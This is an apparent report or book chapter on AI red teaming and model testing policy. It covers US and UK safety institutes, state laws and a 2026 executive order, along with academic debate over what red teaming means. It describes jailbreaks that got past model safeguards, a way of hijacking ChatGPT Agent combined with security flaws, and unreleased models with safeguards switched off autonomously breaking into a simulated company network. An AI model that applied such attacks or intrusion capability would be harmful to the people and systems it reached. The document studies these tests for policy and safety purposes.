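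New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern and uses the same thresholds. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework. All frontier developers must publish reports on their models and notify the state of a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The cause must be a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. This definition does not cover bias, which was one of the subjects at DEF CON and in the voluntary commitments.

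The public will see the frameworks and model reports but not the incident reports, which are exempt from New York's public-records law. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and reports that an Illinois law will also take effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three state laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

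### From choice to obligation

| Text | Who tests | For what | Who sees the results | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that signed, with outside experts | Weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, self-copying, societal risks | The public, through company reports | No stated consequence |
| Order 14110, 2023 | Developers above the threshold report tests; no explicit duty to run them | At first, biological weapons, software flaws, influence on events, self-replication | The federal government | The company describes its safety measures |
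| G7 code, 2023 | Developers that choose to follow it | Safety, security and societal risks | The public, through company reports | The developer should reduce the risk |
| NIST profile, 2024 | Organisations that choose to use it | 12 risks of generative AI | The organisation | The organisation decides |
| Japan's guide, 2024 | Organisations that choose to use it | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit | The organisation's managers | An improvement plan |
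| EU AI Act and Code, 2025 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks | The AI Office | More safeguards or no release; possible fines or recall |
| California, 2026 | Large developers, by methods they choose | Catastrophic risks | The public, in summary | The company must follow its own framework |
| New York, 2027 | Large developers, under their own frameworks | Catastrophic risks | The public, through company reports | Fines for breaking the law |

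Before July 2023, AI companies decided for themselves whether to red-team their models. In the commitments made that month, a few companies publicly promised to do so. Biden's order added a duty to report results to the government, which ended when Trump revoked the order. In the European Union, adversarial testing became a legal obligation in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to punish companies that neglect it. Many more government texts mention red teaming than require it, since most only recommend the practice or leave the method to the developer.

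## The United States and Britain turn to national-security testing, 2025 to 2026

Most of the laws and codes written since 2023 leave testing to companies or to evaluators the companies choose. Britain and the United States also set up government offices to test models. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, and the Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute the next day, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit. It grew out of a task force that his government had founded earlier that year with £100 million.

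### Access by agreement

Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. At Bletchley, leading developers accepted that governments should test new models before release but settled few of the details. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the main companies had still not given the British institute pre-release access. Anthropic let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's launch that June. On 29 August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that covered major new models before and after release.

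Companies had a reason to cooperate because government testers could draw on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that their own staff normally could not see. The two governments had also agreed in April to work together on tests, so a developer could deal with both institutes at once.

The institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and attacked its safeguards. The American testers used jailbreaks that were already public and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. Anthropic could learn from the tests before it released the model, but customers had to wait for the report, which appeared four weeks after the release.

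### New names and narrower missions

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended developers' duty to report red-team results to the government. The American institute survived because the order had not created it. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI survived too, since both companies had signed voluntarily.

Britain changed its institute first, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, the US vice-president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Because of the timing, some observers saw the new name as a gesture to Washington, but the British government's own worries about crime and cyberattacks could also explain it. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but his department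 announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

On 3 June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed in NIST and remained the companies' main point of contact for voluntary testing.

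| Institute | Stated scope in 2023 | Stated scope in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Everything from bias and misinformation to humanity's loss of control over AI | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, with no focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| United States | Dangerous capabilities, discrimination by algorithms, labelling of AI-generated content, privacy | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons; security flaws and hostile influence in foreign AI; resistance to foreign regulation of American products |

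The stated scope changed more than the work did. The British institute had always put much of its effort into weapons and hacking, and after the renaming it continued to study loss of control and some social effects. In 2025, for example, its researchers helped run a very large experiment on whether chatbots can change people's political opinions. Research on bias suffered more, because staff and companies learned from the announcement that it was no longer a priority.

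In the United States, officials gave "bias" a different meaning. *WIRED* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. The instructions dropped AI safety and fairness from the skills NIST wanted and asked for work on "ideological bias". That July, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which told agencies to buy politically neutral language models. Players at DEF CON in 2023 had tried to make models treat a minority group worse than a majority, but by 2025 the administration's main complaint was that models had absorbed liberal politics.

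CAISI also began to test foreign models for political slant. In September 2025 it compared models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with American ones, and counted how often each repeated misleading claims favoured by the Chinese Communist Party. It also reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI used the same attacks on all the models, which makes the comparison more informative than a success rate for one model alone. But its mission includes promoting American AI, so it had an interest in the outcome.

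The cooperation with American companies led to security fixes as well as ratings. OpenAI reported in the same month that CAISI had found two unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent could take control of the systems it could reach, succeeding about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. No account of the 2023 DEF CON contest describes a repair as specific as this. The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse.

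### The order of June 2026

The second Trump administration spent its first sixteen months without a presidential order on testing new models. Trump was due to sign one in front of technology executives on 21 May 2026, but cancelled the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He signed a revised version on 2 June.

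The revision cut the government's period for examining a model from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice-President Vance who works at the lobbying firm BGR, called it "a minor win for the tech industry" in the firm's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He considered the rest much the same as earlier drafts, including parts that companies had complained about.

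The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the full text of the order, number 14409. The order applies to "covered frontier models", a category that depends on a model's skill at hacking. Officials had 60 days to develop classified tests and decide how well a model must do on them to qualify. The director of the NSA decides whether each model qualifies after consulting other officials. A company could work out for itself whether its model was covered by Biden's order, but under Trump's it has to ask the government, and outsiders cannot work out the answer because the tests are secret. The newer test is closer to the danger that worries officials because it measures hacking ability directly.

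The review has three voluntary steps. A developer can first ask whether a model still in development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", who receive the model early and use it to protect important systems.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to the trusted partners, although news reports usually described them as a review before public release. The order does not say how long those partners should have the model before the public does, so the whole process could take longer than a month.

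Three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) through the NSA, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department takes part only through NIST, one of the bodies the three must consult. The order does not mention CAISI. Biden had given NIST and the Commerce Department the leading roles in 2023. In 2026, the NSA, whose red team broke into government networks in 1997, decides which AI models need special attention.

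Much of the order is about defending against hackers. It calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry can share newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The government is therefore testing models partly because it wants to use them.

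The order does not let officials block a release. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It cites no particular statute, only the president's general authority, whereas Biden had relied on the Defense Production Act. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's note to clients, says taking part may still become an industry norm. A company that refused would have to explain to customers, and perhaps to the Pentagon, why its rivals had agreed.

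Officials may also have other ways to stop a model. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes Washington "pulling the plug" on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos in June and says the model returned in July with the government involved. This is weak evidence for such a serious step, but if the post is right, officials stopped a release in the same month that Trump signed an order disclaiming any licensing power.

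### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited industry partners to discuss it on 4 August. Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests assessed whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, and that AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks earlier.

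Large developers got to read the framework, but the public and most makers of open-source models did not, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Groups from both left and right asked the White House to publish it. Secrecy can be justified for the test questions, since a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them and escape the designation. It is harder to justify for procedural rules, such as how long a review lasts or who may see the model.

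On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a non-profit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The complaint called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*.

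The government at first seemed to comply, releasing 132 pages within two weeks, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the framework had been revealed only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but officials refused to produce the main documents, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

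Their letter of 30 October did reveal what kinds of document exist, because the government has to list whatever it withholds. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list, which comes to 60 pages:

| Withheld records | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 |
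| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 |

The government argued that publishing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It withheld the 28 messages partly because officials had drawn the names of trusted partners from companies' confidential customer lists.

Officials began clearing early users more than a month before they finished writing the framework. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority, the government cited a draft of the order dated three days after Trump had refused to sign the earlier version.

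Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, puts Protect Democracy's case more strongly, saying that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them. The list supports the claim about customers, since it includes 28 messages about who may have early access, but nothing in it shows officials blocking a release. The framework might settle the matter, but as of Bot Mutiny's November report, no court had ruled on the refusal to disclose it.

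### Who tests first

In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, not to give new models to Britain's institute until US agencies had examined them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies." The Russian business daily Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) that Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

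The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British, so the White House request may not explain both refusals. The British government could not require the companies to submit their models. Its institute had spent nearly three years building expertise and working relationships, but a request from another government was enough to interrupt those relationships.

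The interruption was short. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind and would let developers share models with Britain before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the news as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work. Neither report explains the reversal, but it is consistent with the British institute's testing of an unreleased OpenAI model a month later.

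The two governments disagreed about who should test the models first and who should control access to them, but neither argued against testing. In 2024 their institutes had tested Claude and OpenAI's o1 together, and a developer could treat the two institutes as a single partner. By September 2026 the White House thought an ally should have to wait to learn what a model could do.

### A test on a simulated company

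The British institute publishes much more about its tests than the American government does. Its most demanding tests take place on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without human help. They differ from the DEF CON exercise, in which people attacked the models.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a cyber range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's full simulations. The institute concluded from this that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

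The institute then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, reviewed the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not deliberately leave a weak route for a model to find, and they followed many of the usual defensive practices, so a model had to discover its own way in.

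The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two of the three OpenAI models broke into the network every time they completed a run. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the times and the estimated costs of running the models:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
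|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so the five months spent building the range are a poor benchmark for that time, although some newspapers contrasted the two. Nobody has published a time for human attackers on the same range.

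If the runs were independent, twelve successes in a row rule out a true success rate below roughly 78% against this network, at the usual 95% confidence level. The figure does not apply to other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one.

The institute also observed the models forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools, which it had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

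Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one would be. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released product. The network had automated defences, but nobody was watching it or responding to the intrusion, so Zero Energy could not test whether anybody would notice an attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no passwords, but they started in much the same position as an intruder who already had a foothold. The next version will test entry from outside separately from movement within the network.

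The lack of internet access worked against the models. The range was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the range shows only that a model can do this much. That is a fair description of the models' general ability, but a less fair one of the danger to a well-guarded company, since alert defenders might have stopped some of the attacks.

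Switching off the safeguards was still sensible. Safeguards can fail, and somebody could steal a model or run it without them. A government that wants to prepare for those cases needs to know what the model can do when no safeguards are working.

The test also let a public body check part of a company's assessment of its own model. OpenAI had rated GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale, and the institute's findings supported the rating. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for anyone who wanted fuller access. Peter Haigh warned in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI had changed the risks for every organisation.

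The institute tested an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI published its system card on 17 November. The public learned the results two weeks later. Four days may be enough to adjust a product's safeguards, but it is hardly enough for an outside body to investigate a worrying result, repeat the test and argue for a delay.

### What survived the change of government

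Testing before release continued in both countries after Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024 and Trump replaced Biden six months later. The new governments renamed the institutes they had inherited but kept the staff's access to unreleased models. Voluntary agreements probably helped, because Trump could revoke Biden's reporting duty by signing an order, while ending the tests would have meant giving up information that his security agencies wanted.

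The range of subjects narrowed. Biden's order had asked for red-team results on biological weapons and self-replication as well as cyberattacks. Trump's order concerns only hacking, though CAISI's own mission still includes biological and chemical weapons. Both institutes' stated missions no longer include discrimination. The reporting duty in Biden's order had also left it out at first, so the later governments extended a preference for security subjects that was already visible in 2023.

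Control within the American government also moved from NIST, a civilian standards agency, towards the NSA, and much less of the record is now public. NIST's guidance for Biden's order was published. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the British range are also public, along with the cost of each run and the problems with the setup, but the score that would make the same model a "covered frontier model" in the United States is classified.

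## The dispute over what counts as red teaming

Governments began to rely on red teaming before its practitioners had agreed on what it was. Even the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledged "a lack of clarity on how to define 'AI red teaming'". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six published exercises and 104 research papers. It found no consensus on the scope of red teaming or on how to judge its success.

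### Six exercises and 104 papers

The six exercises tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the mixed set of models at DEF CON in 2023. For Claude 2, Anthropic's testers looked for specific dangers to national security. More often, organisations asked testers to look for "harmful" behaviour in general, hoping that a vague request would produce a wide range of attacks. Testers who were short of time tended to repeat attacks that had already worked.

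The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds or other language models. Crowdworkers and convention visitors had between 30 and 50 minutes for a task, while two companies reported six or seven months of testing before release. Some experts could use a version of the model without safeguards. Organisers published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found for only three of the six exercises, and only Anthropic released a full set of attacks, the 38,961 from 2022. None published the full cost. An outsider could not tell whether one model had done better than another or had just faced an easier test.

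Feffer and colleagues sorted the 104 research papers by the kind of risk they dealt with. They called a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about what counts as an instance of it, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if people agree that it is always unacceptable, as with a leak of private data. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks and 19 only with consentive ones. The researchers concluded that the field was spending too much effort on replies that might be acceptable in some contexts. Their sorting is open to dispute, however, because they count writing material for fraudulent emails as unacceptable in any situation, yet Slack's red team sends such emails to test the company's staff.

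Feffer and his co-authors called red teaming a valuable "big-tent idea". In all six cases, testers had found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. But the researchers said that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about a model "verges on security theater", meaning measures that give an impression of safety without providing much of it. If a company does not say what its testers found and what it fixed, red teaming can become "approval-stamping", in which the company announces only that the tests took place.

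None of the six exercises led the developer to withhold its model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers found their cases through public reports, and a company that abandons a model has little reason to report on it. They also accepted that companies may test more thoroughly in private. The record on fixing flaws is more troubling. Other researchers told OpenAI that ChatGPT could be made to repeat its training data, but the company changed the product only after they published the flaw 90 days later.

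### Imitating a real attacker

Specialists in computer security think much AI red teaming does not imitate a realistic attacker. After DEF CON in 2023, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, reported that some experts consider typing prompts into a chatbot closer to stress-testing software than to breaking into a network. Participants at DEF CON tried to get bad answers from the models, but they did not try to steal a model or corrupt its training data, as a real attacker might. CSET added that a definition of red teaming based on prompts leaves out every AI system that does not work with language.

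Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for the security view in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Three of them, including Feffer, had also worked on the 2024 survey. They regard imitating an adversary as the defining feature of red teaming, and want AI red teaming to become a branch of the older practice in computer security. An attacker takes the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the model or in the software around it. A team that tests only the model may work hard on a jailbreak for information anyone could find with a web search.

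One study compared 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on security red teams to show how far apart the two fields are. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers described agreeing terms with the system's owner beforehand, scanning for weak points or exploiting ordinary software. The figures cover published research, which may differ from what company teams do. For example, an academic who tests a jailbreak on a downloaded model has no owner to agree terms with.

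Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to adopt rules of engagement, the terms that a security team and its client agree on before an exercise. These cover the scope, the kind of attacker to imitate, what the testers must not touch, their legal protection and when they may publish. The testers then have to explain how serious the flaws are, and the client has to work with them on repairs. Organisations also need to warn others whose systems may have the same flaws. For example, Google released models that could leak training data after OpenAI had dealt with the same weakness.

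Some researchers reply that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate reporting centres and bounties for AI flaws, and they fear that adopting computer security practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and her co-authors answer that security testers have already adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices.

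That answer is convincing for theft and intrusion, but less so for biased or distressing replies, which often involve no attacker, as in DeepMind's 2022 experiment. Sinha and her co-authors accept that computer security does not usually deal with such harms, and advise red teams to consult psychologists or sociologists. But a team that works with a psychologist to study how a chatbot affects lonely users is no longer mainly imitating an adversary.

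### Questioning the plan

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that security specialists had already made red teaming too narrow by treating it as strictly adversarial. They return to the military idea of challenging a plan before anyone carries it out, and a test of a finished model comes too late to do that.

They keep model testing as the "micro-level" part of the work. The "macro-level" part follows the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. If a government office were planning a chatbot for benefit claimants, the team would ask whether claimants need one before anybody checked whether it could be tricked. Lawyers, managers and ethicists would take part as well as engineers.

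Majumdar and colleagues say an organisation should rank the problems its red team finds, deal with the important ones and check that the repairs have not caused new faults. They do not expect it to fix everything, but they write that without these steps red teaming is "merely a performative exercise".

This proposal's breadth is a problem, because a team that examines every decision from a system's conception to its retirement does much of what risk managers and lawyers already do. The Defense Science Board's 2003 definition of red teaming had the same problem, since it included general advisory boards. Still, only a review that starts at the idea stage could lead an organisation to drop a bad idea before spending money on it.

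### What a result can prove

The dispute is also about how much a successful exercise shows. In *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) draw on interviews and on fieldwork at DEF CON to argue that red teaming works when everyone can agree that the testers have found a flaw, such as a chatbot revealing a hidden credit card number. They think it works badly for qualities such as fairness, because people who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about the result. They would use it alongside impact assessments, outside audits and public consultation, and they reject its use as "a seal of approval".

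Friedler and colleagues want the flaws to be well defined in advance, but they also value red teaming for finding "unknown unknowns", and these two aims are hard to combine. The 21 tasks at DEF CON were specific, so the contest did not cover kinds of harm that nobody had listed. Some participants therefore thought it was not red teaming at all.

In its 2023 article, CSET asked for a shared definition that would cover both safety (harm from misuse or malfunction) and security against attackers. Without one, it warned, a legal requirement to red-team would be "wide open for interpretation". A shared definition was still far off when CSET held a workshop in December 2024 for people from universities, government and companies. CSET (2025) reported that participants generally agreed that red teaming uses adversarial methods, but noted that some researchers and red teamers reject even that. There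 were no accepted best practices, and people often used the term interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means testing a model to learn what it can do. Organisations also had different purposes. A company may be checking whether its product is faulty, while a security agency may be checking whether a model can help with weapons.

CSET also wrote that red teaming "does not improve security, it only attempts to measure it", whereas Anthropic's 2022 definition included updating the model. A reader who follows Anthropic's definition will assume that a red-teamed model is safer than it was before, while on CSET's view the exercise shows only what happened under certain conditions.

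There is also dispute over whether red teaming counts as measurement. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a later document in which Anthropic describes red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to quantitative tests. Automated attacks blur the distinction between qualitative and quantitative, because they produce a success rate that looks like a benchmark score.

### The people who do the testing

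How testers define red teaming depends partly on their employer and training. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Contractors saw themselves as simulated hackers. A tester inside a technology company said he was evaluating how systems and users reacted, and a risk-management expert compared the work to content moderation. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, found a similar split in 22 interviews with people who create or evaluate collections of test prompts. Interviewees treated red teaming as exploration or as a classification problem, depending on their discipline.

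Employers influenced what the Chinese testers could do more than definitions did. Eleven testers said testing began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise that they should let the defenders win. Another team got into the system behind a weather-forecasting product and produced false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might make good publicity on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the attacks to stop. Security specialists recommend this kind of realistic testing, but the team, like the FAA's airport testers, had no sponsor who wanted the results.

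Regulation could narrow the work further. The risk-management expert, invited to test a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. An engineer at an online shop said her company would aim to be "the second least" compliant in its industry, since regulators would focus only on the worst.

The interviews cannot show how common such attitudes are. Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants' contacts, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. The keyword list also reflects China's controls on speech, which a Western developer would not face. But the engineer's reasoning could apply wherever a regulator punishes only the worst offenders, and in any country a tester with a fixed list will miss harms that are not on it.

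In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) at Microsoft's research division ask who decides what counts as harm. Their essay draws on earlier studies, many of them about content moderation. In the early days of social media, companies left such decisions to their own engineers and other employees, who often underestimated the abuse that women and minorities received. Under one early rule, moderators were to take down whatever made them feel bad. AI developers now face much the same problems, from hate speech to child abuse, and they too mostly settle the definitions privately.

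Gillespie and colleagues see the same pattern in who does the work at social media and AI companies. Social media companies began with their own staff and later relied on contractors, often overseas, who had lower pay and less protection. AI companies have begun to hire crowdworkers and outside firms. Staff testers have more secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements can prevent them from speaking publicly about their findings.

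Some content moderators have developed post-traumatic stress disorder after repeatedly viewing violent or abusive material, and several groups have sued their employers. Red teamers see similar material, but they also have to provoke it, sometimes by imagining what a trafficker or a racist would ask. Gillespie and his co-authors warn that this can cause "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own moral code. There is little direct research on red teamers, and the risk must be far greater for someone who does this every day than for a visitor who spends 50 minutes at DEF CON. Gillespie and his co-authors nevertheless question the DEF CON organisers' belief that their event was safe because nobody used the therapists on call. People may avoid a therapist because of stigma or because they do not realise they need help.

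According to the Chinese interviews, most of the testers' companies offered no formal psychological support. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, and in another project six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers on the defending side. One of the two women in the study said that managers had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men complained that it was affecting their lives. This comes mainly from her account, so the practice may be peculiar to one company. Still, the choice of comparison matters, because an employer who thinks of red teaming as hacking may not consider the protections that moderators have had to fight for.

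### What a loose definition allows, and what it costs

Some people see an advantage in leaving the term open. Zhang, Milton and colleagues, who include academics and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI, accept in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that the meaning of red teaming changes as the practice develops. Kennedy and colleagues admit that red teaming "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation" but still want many more members of the public to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability* credits the 2023 DEF CON contest with opening red teaming to amateurs, after it had been limited to professionals inside companies.

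A strict security definition of red teaming would have excluded some of that contest's most useful discoveries. Carlos Moreno was not imitating an attacker when he asked about an Oklahoma politician and got an answer that left out racist laws. A developer would still want to know about the omission, and a Tulsa resident was more likely to notice it than an engineer in California.

The cost of a loose definition falls on people who have to rely on a statement that a company has red-teamed its product. Suppose a law requires every bank to red-team its customer chatbot before launch, but does not define the term. Four banks comply in different ways:

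| What the bank did | What it might find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paid 50 people to chat for half an hour each | Offensive or false replies that are easy to get | Attacks that need skill or patience |
| Ran 10,000 stored prompts | Known faults that have returned | New kinds of attack |
| Hired hackers to reach customer records through the chatbot | Routes to private data | Bad advice to honest customers |
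| Asked lawyers, staff and customers to challenge the plan | Reasons not to use a chatbot for people in debt | Technical weaknesses |

Each bank can truthfully tell the regulator that it has done red teaming. An official who checks only whether red teaming was done cannot know which of them has protected its customers' records.

Real exercises vary at least as much as these invented ones. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and identified thirteen ways in which the instructions and conditions differed. Some testers were told only to make the AI behave badly, while others were given a named risk with detailed categories. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Two exercises that test the same system for the same class of harm may have almost entirely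 different instructions.

The researchers then ran more than 20,000 automated attacks, using the same attacking program but varying the instructions and the target model. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while changing the target shifted them by about 1.31. The kind of harm therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model. Human testers might respond differently, and a single AI model judged all the replies. But the exact figures do not affect Feffer and colleagues' conclusion that an exercise cannot show that a model is free of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. They want organisations to publish, or at least describe, their instructions alongside any success rate.

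A regulator can ask for such details without settling what the term means. In the 2024 survey, Feffer and his co-authors proposed a list of questions for this purpose. Before the exercise, the organisers should state which version of the model they will test, which threat they have in mind and how much risk is acceptable. They should then record who took part, with what instructions and resources. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report and who is responsible for fixing any problems found. The European Union's code of practice calls for much of this information, whereas Biden's order left most of it open. In comments to NIST on the order, even companies with experience of red teaming asked for concrete guidance.

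Detailed reporting takes time and money, which could discourage the volunteers that a loose definition includes. Whoever relies on the result should therefore be responsible for the reporting. A community group that looks for bias in its own language need not answer every question on the list, but a company that cites the group's work as evidence of safety should.

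## The explanation from public-private cooperation

One explanation for the spread of red teaming is public-private cooperation, meaning joint work by government, companies and non-profit groups on a problem that none of them can handle alone. As a causal argument, it runs as follows:

1. Governments wanted to know how dangerous the new language models were, but they lacked access to the models and people who could test them.
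2. AI companies had both, but outsiders had little reason to believe a company's account of its own product.
3. Non-profit groups brought the two sides together in shared exercises.
4. The exercises gave officials and companies a common method, which they then wrote into commitments, guidance and law.

On this view, red teaming became an official expectation because it solved a practical problem for everyone involved. Without the exercises, companies would have kept testing in private and governments would have had to find another approach.

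### Who makes the argument

The people who make this argument most confidently took part in the exercises. Mislove, of the White House science office, wrote in August 2023 that his office had helped to design that month's DEF CON contest, and that the event "helped to create norms" for continuous testing by outsiders. The organisers were still analysing the results, so he was expressing a hope more than reporting a finding.

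Kennedy and colleagues give the fullest account of what governments lacked. They argue that most people who can red-team AI on a large scale work for AI developers, and that public bodies have not usually seen testing as something they could contribute to. Firms that build products on another company's model may be unable or unwilling to test it, and so trust the developer. As a remedy, they propose "cooperative" public exercises, which they think most countries that develop AI could run. Three of the group work for Humane Intelligence, which organised such exercises, and another works for the Singapore agency that held one. In 2025 they wrote that few people had yet tried the method, which is hard to reconcile with the cooperation argument's claim that shared exercises had already begun turning into rules by 2023.

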